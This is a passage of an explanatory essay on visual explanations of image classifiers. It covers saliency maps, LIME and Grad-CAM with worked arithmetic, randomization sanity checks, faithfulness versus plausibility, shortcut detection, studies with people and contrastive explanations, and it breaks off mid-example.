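# Visual explanations of image classifiers and the understanding they are meant to produce

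## Image classifiers and the question of why an image got its class

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and gives a score to each class in a fixed list, such as breeds of dog, musical instruments or kinds of tumour. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Their makers show the network labelled images and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until the right labels tend to get the highest scores, rather than writing rules for telling the classes apart. A network can become very accurate this way while its makers still cannot say why it gave a particular image its class. A visual explanation is a picture, or a picture with words, meant to answer that question. People want such explanations in fields where a wrong label can do serious harm, such as medical diagnosis, and engineers want them to find a network's faults before putting it to use. Researchers have devised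 many kinds of visual explanation, but they agree much less on what a person should understand after looking at one.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph enters the classifier as a block of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, that makes 150,528 numbers. Researchers developed most of the early methods of visual explanation for convolutional networks. The first layer of such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. Each filter produces a grid called a feature map, with large values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. Early filters tend to match edges and patches of colour. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, so they can match larger arrangements, such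 as an eye or a row of strings, though their feature maps are coarser.

The last layer combines the final feature maps into one number per class, the class score (in technical papers, the logit). Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write the whole classifier as a function S that takes d input values and returns C scores, one for each class. A further step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

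p(c) = exp S(c) / (exp S(1) + exp S(2) + … + exp S(C))

The results are all positive and add up to one. Many newer classifiers use transformers, which split the image into patches and combine information across them, but they also output one score per class.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave a photograph of a dog and an acoustic guitar to Inception, a network that Google had trained. The network wrongly ranked electric guitar first, with a probability of 0.32, followed by acoustic guitar at 0.24 and Labrador at 0.21. All the other classes together had the remaining 0.23.

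The softmax makes each class's probability depend on the scores of all the classes. The ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, so probabilities of 0.32 for electric guitar and 0.24 for acoustic guitar mean that electric guitar's score was higher by about 0.29, the natural logarithm of 4/3. A class's probability can also rise while its own score stays the same, because another class's score has fallen. If covering the guitar's sound hole raises the probability of electric guitar, that increase alone doesn't show whether the sound hole had counted against electric guitar or in favour of acoustic guitar.

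An explanation needs a target class, the class whose score it is meant to explain. This is usually the class with the highest score, but it can be another. Ribeiro and colleagues explain each class separately, and for one photograph they made a picture for each of the three leading classes.

### Kinds of visual explanation

The pictures that Ribeiro and colleagues made with their method, LIME, are a simple form of heatmap (called a saliency map in many papers), an image overlay that colours pixels or regions by their importance to a class score. Every heatmap comes from an attribution method, a procedure that computes how much each pixel or region contributed to the score. LIME greys out many random combinations of regions and records how the probability of the target class changes. In the picture for electric guitar, the ten most important regions stay visible and the rest of the photograph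 is grey. The visible regions include the fretboard, which the researchers took to be the reason the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

Other kinds of explanation would treat the same photograph differently. A counterfactual image is an image changed so that the classifier puts it in a different class. For this photograph, it might show the same dog and guitar with the neck redrawn so that "acoustic guitar" gets the highest score. A concept is a property that a person can recognise across images, and an explanation by concepts might list "fretted neck" or "glossy surface" with a number for how much each one raised the score. A prototype is a stored patch of a training image with which a classifier compares new images. An explanation by prototypes would show the neck of this guitar beside the neck of an electric guitar from the training set, and the person would judge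 the resemblance. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that doctors do something similar when they defend a treatment by citing earlier cases.

Different kinds of explanation can express different reasons for a classification. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that if a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no selection of regions will explain the label, since the tone is everywhere in the image. An explanation that uses concepts could easily name the tone. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accordingly treats attribution as the narrow problem of dividing a single prediction among the input features, and explanation as a broader category that also includes examples, counterfactuals and concepts.

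### Displaying, reporting and understanding

If the target class is Labrador and an attribution method returns a heatmap that colours the dog's head, most people would find the result sensible. The heatmap certainly displays some pixels. It may also show what the classifier relied on, and it may lead a person to understand why the image got its score for Labrador. A person can confirm only the first of these by looking at the heatmap.

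*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one with Siberian husky as the target class and one with transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same. Anyone who saw only the husky map would think it explained well how the network recognises huskies, and Rudin complains that researchers commonly show only the map for the correct class.

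Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on the classifier. They computed heatmaps for a trained network by several methods, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmaps. Randomizing the weights removes what the network learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change. Heatmaps from plain gradients (how much the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel) changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last feature maps. Heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a classifier. With some other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible even though the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched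 the original.

A method that mostly traces edges will highlight a dog's head for any network, trained or not, because the head is full of edges. The map therefore gives no evidence either way about whether the trained network used the head, though it very likely did. Not all heatmaps have this problem. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the same test to a transformer classifier designed to produce its own heatmaps, and those maps changed a good deal when the weights were randomized.

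Even if the map correctly shows that the network relied on the dog's head, a person may still not know why the image scored as it did for Labrador. As Rudin argues, knowing which part of an image a network uses does not tell anyone what the network does with that part. The network might have used the shape of the muzzle, the colour of the fur or the set of the ears, and the head might have counted just as much towards golden retriever. The viewer may not notice that anything is missing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that a vivid graphic can give people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the network correctly.

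### Two readings of the question

"Why is this image in this class?" can mean either why the classifier gave this output or what makes the image an instance of the class. When the classifier is right, a single answer may seem to serve for both. In the guitar example, the instrument is not an electric guitar, so there is no answer to what makes it one. There is still an answer to why Inception put electric guitar first, and Ribeiro and colleagues think it is the fretboard.

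*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. An introspection explanation describes how the system reached its output, for example that the image is a western grebe because filter 2 has a high activation. A justification explanation describes how the visible evidence fits the output, for example that this is a western grebe because it has red eyes. The researchers built a system for justification because they thought it might be more useful to people who know nothing about the inside of a network.

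Hendricks and colleagues built a system that writes a sentence from the image and the predicted class. They trained it on descriptions that people had written for 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and rewarded it when a separate program could identify the species from the sentence alone. They wanted each sentence to be true of the image and to distinguish its class. A description such as "A large bird with a white neck and black back" is true of the grebe in the photograph but would also fit a Laysan albatross. A definition is the same for every grebe and may mention features that the photograph does not show. However, the training does not check whether the classifier relied on the features a sentence mentions, such as the grebe's red eye. *Generating Visual Explanations* acknowledges this, as does *Attentive Explanations* (2016), which pairs written justifications with heatmaps and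 grants that introspection is the better guide to how the network makes its decisions.

A similar choice arises in methods that attribute a model's output to its input features. Many of them use Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players, with the features as the players. To calculate a feature's share, the method must estimate what the model would output without that feature, which means replacing its value. The method can choose the replacement without regard to the remaining features, which can produce inputs that never occur in practice, or it can use a value that normally accompanies them. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on whether an explanation should be true to the model or to the data, and that this depends on the application. Different choices did better in its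 examples from credit risk and biology. The parallel with the two readings is loose, since patterns in a dataset are not the same thing as what makes a bird a grebe. But in both cases one answer is about the program and the other is about what the program was meant to learn, and researchers still disagree about which one an explanation should give.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms for judging an explanation, faithfulness and plausibility, come from work on language systems. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the classifier relies on, and plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that many researchers conflated the two or never stated which one they were measuring. Their example of plausibility without any guarantee of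 faithfulness is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Hendricks and colleagues had built nearly the same thing for birds. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful account of why a program rated a defendant likely to reoffend may be worse off than a judge with no account at all.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful. Someone who could tell by inspection that it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparing explanations with answers that people have marked as correct. For images, this excludes the natural test of checking whether the heatmap for a picture of a dog falls on the dog. If the classifier recognised Labradors by the lawns they tend to sit on, a faithful heatmap would colour the grass and fail this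 test.

It is less clear what should replace human judgement. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) note in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that ordinary datasets come with no true attribution to compare against, so they altered datasets so that they knew in advance which features mattered. Other researchers use indirect measures, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

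Most of these methods give post hoc explanations, which are computed for a classifier that was not built to be readable. Lipton sees an advantage in this, because the engineer can keep the most accurate network available and explain it afterwards. Rudin objects that an explanation that matched the network in every respect would be the network, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. She would rather build classifiers that people can read from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that explanations lose information, and propose assessing how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, instead of labeling it faithful or unfaithful. They would apply the same tests to classifiers advertised as readable.

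### An underspecified goal

The faithfulness and plausibility of an explanation do not settle what a person has to grasp to understand why an image got its class, and researchers have admitted for a decade that this is vague. Lipton found papers claiming that their models were interpretable without defining the word. He suggested that either everyone agreed on a definition but nobody had written it down, or the term was ill-defined, and his survey of the literature pointed to the latter. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, thought that evaluation relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it". They did not dismiss this standard, since people must do the understanding, but it gives no way to decide whether a model that uses few features is easier to understand than one that uses few prototypes.

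Defining explainability in terms of the user helps only to a point. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, define it as the user's ability to understand the system's logic, but observe that two users may take different explanations from the same output. Some of this disagreement could be harmless. Doshi-Velez and Kim suspect that a doctor with a minute at the bedside and a scientist with a free afternoon need different things from an explanation. If so, there may be no single goal to specify.

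Researchers have developed methods and experiments for four views of what it means to understand why an image got its class. The most familiar view is that a person understands the classification when they see where in the image the evidence lies. A second is that the person must know why the image got this class rather than a particular alternative, such as electric guitar rather than acoustic guitar. A third is that the person must be able to predict what the classifier will output. A fourth is that the person must know which features the classifier learned from its training images, including any unrelated to the class.

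## The view that an explanation shows where the evidence is

On this view, people understand why an image got its class when they see which part of the image drove the score, because they can then judge for themselves whether that part is a good reason for the label. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "wolf" and the heatmap is brightest over the snow at the animal's feet. Anyone who knows what a wolf is can tell that snow is a poor reason for the label, without knowing anything about filters or weights. If the heatmap were brightest over the animal's head, the same person would have some grounds for accepting the label.

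The view is attractive because an explanation only has to show what evidence the classifier used. People can judge that evidence from what they already know about wolves, guitars and tumours. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts that a patient has flu. Its explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The list does not show how the program combined this evidence, but a doctor can compare it with what she knows about flu and then accept or reject the prediction. A heatmap is meant to let people do the same with the regions of an image.

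### What the early methods set out to show

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to find the "spatial support" of a class in a given image, and they did this by ranking the pixels by their influence on the class score. They start from a classifier so simple that the ranking is obvious. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values,

S(I) = w · I + b

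then the size of each weight in w gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from a weighted sum. Close to one particular image I₀, however, a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights are the gradient of the score at that image:

w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds all these weights in a single pass. Each pixel in a colour image has three weights, and Simonyan and colleagues use the largest absolute value. A bright pixel in their heatmap therefore marks a place where a small change to the image would alter the score a lot, but the heatmap does not show whether lightening the image there would raise or lower the score.

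Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, and they tested the idea by entering a competition to draw boxes around objects in photographs. They started from the brightest pixels, used colour to extend the region to the rest of the object, and drew a box around the result. The colour step was necessary because the heatmap might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained on class labels but no boxes.

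The test treats the object's location as the location of the evidence. The two are usually the same, but they differ when a classifier has learned a shortcut, a feature that appears with a class in the training images but does not belong to it, such as the lawns in the Labrador images.

Gradients also describe only the effect of tiny changes to the image. Ribeiro and colleagues note that they are hard to interpret when a classifier is very confident, because the gradient of the probability is then close to zero. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used a more direct test, covering part of the image and checking how the classifier's output changed. If the score for Labrador drops sharply when the dog's head is covered, the head mattered. This method is easy to understand but slow, because the classifier has to run again for every position of the cover.

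LIME builds on the idea of covering up parts of an image, and "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced it, is more explicit about the person who will look at the result. It defines "explaining a prediction" as presenting words or pictures that give a "qualitative understanding of the relationship between the instance's components" and the prediction. For an image, the components are patches. An explanation must be simple enough for its audience, since nobody can take in hundreds of contributing features, and it must match how the classifier behaves on slightly altered versions of the same image. It does not have to describe what the classifier does with a patch.

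In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) gave two criteria for a good visual explanation. It should be class-discriminative, meaning that it picks out only the target class in the image, and it should have a high enough resolution to show fine detail. Their main example is a photograph of a cat and a dog. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that suppresses negative gradients as they pass back through the network, gave nearly the same picture for "tiger cat" as for "boxer", so a viewer could not tell from it which animal supported which class.

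### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer because its filters match complicated patterns, such as parts of objects, while its feature maps still show where in the image each match occurred. In VGG-16, a widely used network, each of these maps is a grid of 14 by 14 values.

The method starts with the score y of the target class, before the softmax. For every feature map A, it computes how much y would respond to a small change at each position, and averages these gradients over the whole map. The average is the map's weight:

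α = (1/Z) × the sum over all positions of ∂y/∂A

where Z is the number of positions. A map with a positive weight counts towards the class and a map with a negative weight counts against it. The method then multiplies each map by its weight, adds up the results, and replaces any negative totals with zero:

heatmap = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Finally, it enlarges this small grid to the size of the photograph and lays it over the top in colour.

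A network with only two feature maps, each of 2 by 2 values, is enough to show the arithmetic. Take "tiger cat" as the target class, and let the maps be

A₁ = [[3, 0], [1, 0]]  and  A₂ = [[1, 2], [0, 0]]

where the first pair of numbers is the top row. If the gradients for the first map are [[4, 2], [1, 1]], they average 2. If those for the second are [[−3, −1], [0, 0]], they average −1. The weighted maps are then

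2 × A₁ = [[6, 0], [2, 0]]  and  −1 × A₂ = [[−1, −2], [0, 0]]

and their sum is [[5, −2], [2, 0]]. Removing the negative value leaves

[[5, 0], [2, 0]]

so the top left quarter of the photograph is bright, the bottom left quarter is fainter, and the right half is blank.

This heatmap shows that the top left quarter mattered most for "tiger cat", but not whether the classifier responded to shape, colour or texture there. The filter behind the first map might match striped fur, an orange colour or the outline of a pointed ear. Any of these filters would produce the same values in A₁ if its pattern occurred in the same places with the same strength, and given the same gradients, the heatmap would also be the same. For a real network, the heatmap adds up hundreds of feature maps in this way and does not show which of them contributed.

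The heatmap in the example loses other information too. The top right quarter held evidence against "tiger cat", with a total of −2, but in the heatmap it looks the same as the bottom right quarter, where neither filter found anything. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values deliberately, because these probably belong to other classes in the image, and they found that heatmaps located objects less well when the values were kept. Averaging also hides differences within a filter's map. In A₁, the score was twice as sensitive to the top left value as the weight of 2 suggests.

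Brightness also does not show how strong the evidence was compared with the evidence for other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues altered their photograph of the cat and the dog, too slightly for a person to notice, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The heatmap for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They count this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust, and it is useful to know that the network still responded to the dog. But someone who saw only that heatmap could not tell that the network had given "boxer" almost no probability.

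The heatmap's resolution is also coarse, and Selvaraju and colleagues concede that it doesn't make clear why the network called this particular cat a tiger cat. To recover the detail, they multiply the enlarged heatmap by the output of Guided Backpropagation. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, shows the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes and leaves out the dog. The fine lines come from Guided Backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test, so the picture may not explain the label even though it appears to.

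### How LIME scores regions

LIME needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, greys some of them out at random, and records the classifier's probability for the target class in each altered image. It then gives each superpixel a weight, chosen so that the weights of the visible superpixels add up as closely as possible to the recorded probability for each altered image. Altered images that resemble the original count for more in this fit. A large positive weight means that the classifier tended to give the target class a higher probability when that superpixel was visible.

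Ribeiro and colleagues' pictures showed only the superpixels with positive weights. Their method took around ten minutes to explain one prediction by the Inception network. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, which probably helps explain why it's still so common. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for images of tissue, lists Grad-CAM's practical advantages for pathologists: it works with existing networks, takes little computation and gives a picture they can inspect by eye.

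A person can recognise a superpixel showing a patch of fretboard more easily than the scattered bright dots of a gradient map. But greying out the patch removes its shape, colour and texture together. If the probability falls, the prediction depended on something in the patch, but LIME cannot show what.

### Studies with people

The best-known evidence for the view comes from a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made bad. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

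The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had called one wolf without snow a husky and one husky in the snow a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent readers decided, by majority, whether each student had named snow or the background as a feature the classifier might use.

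| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the flawed classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

So at least 13 of the 15 students who had missed the snow named it after seeing which regions counted. This is a large change for such a simple kind of picture, and it's close to what the view predicts, since the students saw where the evidence was and worked out for themselves that it was bad. Only two students failed to name snow at the end, so at least one of the three who still trusted the classifier must have known about it.

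The study has limits, some of which its authors acknowledge. The sample was small, and they chose students who already understood how a classifier can learn the wrong thing. No comparison group saw the photographs a second time without explanations, so a second look, or the hint that something might be wrong, could account for part of the change. Nearly half the students had suspected the snow from the two mistakes alone. Snow is also an unusually easy case because it fills its own region of the photograph and is hard to mistake for anything else. Unlike participants in a later experiment with wolves and huskies, the students did not have to predict the classifier's answers for new photographs.

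Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, 43 workers looked at explanations of photographs that each contained two kinds of object, and said which kind each explanation depicted. The researchers made four types of explanation for each of 90 image-class pairs and collected nine answers per explanation. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. Combining Deconvolution, another older method, with Grad-CAM raised accuracy from 53.33% to 61.23%.

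These results support the claim that Grad-CAM separates classes better than the earlier methods. They are less impressive as a measure of what people could see. The paper gives no chance level, but if the two classes were the only possible answers, workers who guessed would have scored 50% on average. Workers using the best method would then have been just 11 points or so above chance, at a task that only required them to recognise an object.

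The second study tested whether explanations help people tell a better classifier from a worse one. The researchers compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, using only photographs that both had classified correctly. On a standard measure of precision, VGG-16 scored 79.09 and AlexNet 69.20. Each of 54 workers saw an explanation from each network and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16. The average rating was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

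The workers picked the better network even though both had given the same answers, so the pictures must have contained some information about quality. Guided Backpropagation alone provided most of that information, and Grad-CAM added about a quarter of a point to the average score. The workers may have seen that VGG-16 relied on better evidence, or they may have preferred the picture that showed the object more neatly. Either would give a positive average, but only the first would support the view.

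Heatmaps also helped Selvaraju and colleagues repair a classifier. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image-search results for each. It did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% on the test images. The heatmaps were bright over faces and hair, and the network had misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The researchers counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the total number of images the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90%.

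### Where the evidence is and what it is

In the doctor and nurse case, the heatmaps highlighted faces. A face shows a person's sex, but also their age and expression, and whether they wear glasses or a surgical cap. The researchers started with the heatmaps, but they also relied on which images the network got wrong and who was in the training set to conclude that sex was the problem.

The main objection to this view is that heatmaps show which pixels are influential but not what those pixels represent, as Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. Rudin's point about the dog's head is similar. The doctor in the flu example had an easier task because her list named the symptoms, while someone viewing a heatmap has to work out what the highlighted pixels show.

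Scholz, Weidmann and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Computer Vision Interpretability*, ran into the problem as political scientists. They wanted to know what made a classifier label some of their more than 140,000 social media images as protests. For one such photograph, the Grad-CAM heatmap was bright over a group of people, but they could not tell whether the classifier had responded to the people themselves, their clothes or the flags among them. For a researcher comparing protests in different countries, these would be quite different findings. A second method, applied to a different kind of network, highlighted smaller areas on a flag, on two spots that they could not identify and on the leaves of a tree.

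They solved this by giving up on heatmaps for this purpose. They used one program to find and name the objects in each image, then trained a second, simpler classifier on the resulting lists. This gives an answer in terms of flags and candles, but because the answer comes from a different classifier, it cannot show what the original network was doing with the crowd.

A defender of the view could answer that the only problem is resolution, and that sharper maps would separate the flags from the clothes. This is partly right. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) argue that Grad-CAM and similar methods are poorly suited to showing fine detail or dependence on colour. They point to medical images, where a tiny burst blood vessel can decide the class. Their method searches for the smallest set of pixels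 whose removal changes the classifier's output. It treats the three colour values of each pixel separately, so it can reveal a classifier's bias towards a particular colour.

Separating the colours helps because it shows what the classifier used as well as where. More precise location alone would not be enough, because some properties occupy exactly the same pixels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of a background texture and an overall colour cast. These can both cover the whole image, so it is hard to judge the importance of either from a heatmap drawn on the image. The study recommends grouping images by what mattered in the network's deeper layers, where such properties are easier to tell apart.

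### Shortcuts in a region of their own

The objection is much weaker when someone already suspects a particular shortcut and that shortcut is in a different part of the image from the object. If a hospital's name appears in the corner of an X-ray and the heatmap is bright there, it hardly matters whether the classifier responded to the shape of the letters or to their brightness. Neither is a sign of the disease, so the engineer knows enough to act. The snow behind the wolves was a similar case.

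Recent tests with planted shortcuts support this. *H-Sets* (2026) tested its attribution method on images of handwritten digits with an added decoy patch. The method located the patch even though the digit was the more meaningful object. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a classifier that had learned to associate a white square in the corner with the class "automobile". On images with the square, the brightest point fell on it 96% of the time in the gradient map and 100% of the time in the Grad-CAM map.

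The textbook also reports results for images without the square. Grad-CAM's brightest point still fell on the empty corner in 92% of them, compared with 56% for the gradient map. The textbook treats this as a reason to trust Grad-CAM more, since the classifier still depended on that corner. A person who saw one of these heatmaps would notice that something was wrong, but could not tell from it that the classifier responds to a white square.

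In another experiment, Grad-CAM did not reveal the cause of an error. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had come to rely on a red patch to recognise sheep, and often classified sheep without the patch as cows. For one of these mistakes, the Grad-CAM heatmap was bright mainly over the sheep. The missing patch had caused the error, which the researchers discovered only by tracing the prediction back to the training images that had influenced it most. It is not clear why the empty corner showed up in one experiment but the missing patch did not in the other. The networks and images were different, and a marker that is always in the same corner may leave a stronger trace there.

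A heatmap that falls on the object therefore cannot rule out that a classifier is using a shortcut. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a controlled counterexample, in which heatmaps were strongly concentrated while the classifiers still depended heavily on the background. A heatmap can also falsely suggest a shortcut. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that heatmaps reflect how conspicuous a feature is, not how informative it is for the task. Its experiments added a pale watermark to photographs of cats and dogs, and its comparisons include sets in which the watermark was associated with one class and sets in which it was not. If heatmaps highlight a conspicuous watermark even when the classifier doesn't use it, a highlighted watermark is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the classifier relies on it.

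A shortcut may also affect only a few images, so somebody has to look at the right ones to find it. *RoentMod* (2025), a study of chest X-rays, notes that heatmaps have exposed visible shortcuts in medical classifiers, but that experts must go through large sets of heatmaps by hand. Hinns and Martens tried to automate this review. They used a program to outline named parts of each image, such as eyes, mane and hooves, then averaged the heatmap within each part and ranked the parts across many images.

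To test the method, Hinns and Martens trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra photographs. The watermark stood out in the rankings once about 15% of the zebra photographs carried it. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would have found the problem later. At the extreme, the classifier called every marked image a zebra and every unmarked one a horse. But they had included "watermark" in the list of parts to outline, and they computed the rankings on test images that all carried the watermark. The result shows that pooled heatmaps can confirm a suspicion early, but not that they would reveal a shortcut nobody had thought of. No one tested whether people would understand the rankings.

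Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, show more exactly where pooled heatmaps stop being useful. They trained one classifier to recognise blond hair in photographs and another to recognise fluid around the lungs in X-rays. In both training sets, nearly all the people with the feature were women and nearly all those without it were men, so the classifiers could use sex as a shortcut.

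For each task, the researchers compared three networks: the suspect network, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to recognise sex. They divided the images into a grid and ranked the squares by their average importance in each network's Grad-CAM heatmaps. The suspect network has probably learned the shortcut if its ranking resembles that of the network trained on sex by more than the balanced network's ranking can explain. The partial correlation that measures this resemblance was between 0.79 and 0.96 for both tasks with the most skewed training data, depending on the type of network, and it fell as the researchers made the training data more balanced.

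The comparison thus detected the shortcut in both the photographs and the X-rays, but located it clearly only in the photographs. There, the squares that contributed most lay over the lower face, where a person might look for signs of sex, and not over the hair. In the X-rays, the contributions were spread out. Achara and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have used the shadow of breast tissue, which extends across much of the image, but they caution that an explanation that makes sense to people may not describe what the network does.

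## The view that an explanation compares one class with another

When Inception misclassified an acoustic guitar as an electric one, LIME's picture showed the fretboard. But acoustic guitars have fretboards too. The picture may explain why the network classified the image as a guitar, but anyone who noticed the mistake would want to know why it labeled the guitar electric rather than acoustic. On the second view of understanding, people understand a classification when they know why the network gave the image one class rather than another. An explanation that tells them this is called a contrastive explanation.

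### Why one thing rather than another

The idea comes from philosophy. Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* starts from the fact that a cause can explain an event to one person and not to another. (He is not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.) An Indian peasant may blame a famine on drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing enough food. Both causes are real, but the peasant wants to know why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official wants to know why there is one in India rather than in other countries. The alternative in such a question is called the foil.

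Peter Lipton proposes that a contrastive explanation should cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If Johnson took steroids and beat Christie in a race, the steroids explain why Johnson won rather than Christie only if Christie took none. If both took them, the steroids may still be the main reason Johnson ran so fast, but they don't explain why he beat Christie.

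Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this idea to computer science after surveying more than 250 publications on explanation, mostly from philosophy and psychology. The first of his four main findings is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, though they often leave the alternative, called the foil, unstated. *Explainable AI* (2017) gives the example of a Mr Jones who opened a window because he was hot. This explanation doesn't help someone who wondered why he didn't turn on the air conditioner instead, since being hot would also have been a reason to turn it on.

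It is not clear whether all why-questions are contrastive. Peter Lipton writes only that many are, whereas *Explainable AI* reports that most researchers on explanation think all of them are. Some philosophers reply that explaining a contrast always involves explaining the plain fact as well. Even the weaker claim raises a problem for heatmaps, because a heatmap for one class can fail to answer the question whenever the viewer has a foil in mind. Contrastive questions may also be easier to answer, because they only require finding the differences between two cases, not the many causes they share.

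### Why shared evidence drops out

The classifier's score for electric guitar was about 0.29 higher than its score for acoustic guitar. Suppose the fretboard added 3 to both scores. It would then help explain why both guitars scored higher than Labrador, but not why electric guitar scored higher than acoustic guitar, because electric guitar would still have led by 0.29 without it. If the fretboard had instead added 3 to electric guitar and only 2.5 to acoustic guitar, the 0.5 difference would account for more than the whole lead. An ordinary heatmap for electric guitar could look the same in both cases.

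An attribution method can take the foil into account by explaining the difference between the two scores instead of a single score. In Grad-CAM, each feature map's weight then becomes its weight for the chosen class minus its weight for the foil. The small network with two feature maps shows what this does. Its weights for "tiger cat" were 2 and −1. Let the foil be "Egyptian cat", with weights of 2 and −3. The contrastive weights are 0 and 2, and the heatmap is

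0 × A₁ + 2 × A₂ = [[2, 4], [0, 0]]

The top left quarter, the brightest part of the ordinary heatmap for "tiger cat", has fallen from 5 to 2. The top right quarter was blank and is now the brightest. The pattern behind the second feature map counted against "tiger cat", but it counted three times as heavily against "Egyptian cat", so it helped "tiger cat" score higher than "Egyptian cat". The ordinary heatmap didn't show this because Grad-CAM replaces negative totals with zero.

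### Sorting heatmaps by the question they answer

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that researchers have never agreed on which question a heatmap answers. They sort the possible questions by whether there is a foil (another class to compare against) and by how broad the class is.

| | Single class | Group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| No foil | Why husky? | Why dog? |
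| With a foil | Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Why car and not truck? |

There are also mixed questions, such as why an image is classified as a husky and not some other dog. The same heatmap can answer one question well and another poorly. Elisha and colleagues point out that the texture of the fur might separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the animal is a dog rather than a cat. Someone who sees the fur highlighted on an unlabelled heatmap can't tell which question the heatmap answers.

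They also propose four scores for questions that involve a foil or a group of classes, since existing tests already cover questions such as "Why husky?". The score for a choice between two classes tests a heatmap meant to explain why an image is B and not A. To compute it, they black out the 10% of pixels that rank highest in the heatmap, run the classifier again and subtract the probability of B from the probability of A. They repeat this for 20% of the pixels, and so on up to 90%, and take the area under the resulting curve. A higher score is better, because removing the pixels that favour B over A should lower the probability of B and raise that of A.

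Here is one masking step with invented probabilities, where B is husky and A is shih-tzu. One heatmap highlights the blue eyes and fur pattern, and the other highlights the nose and legs.

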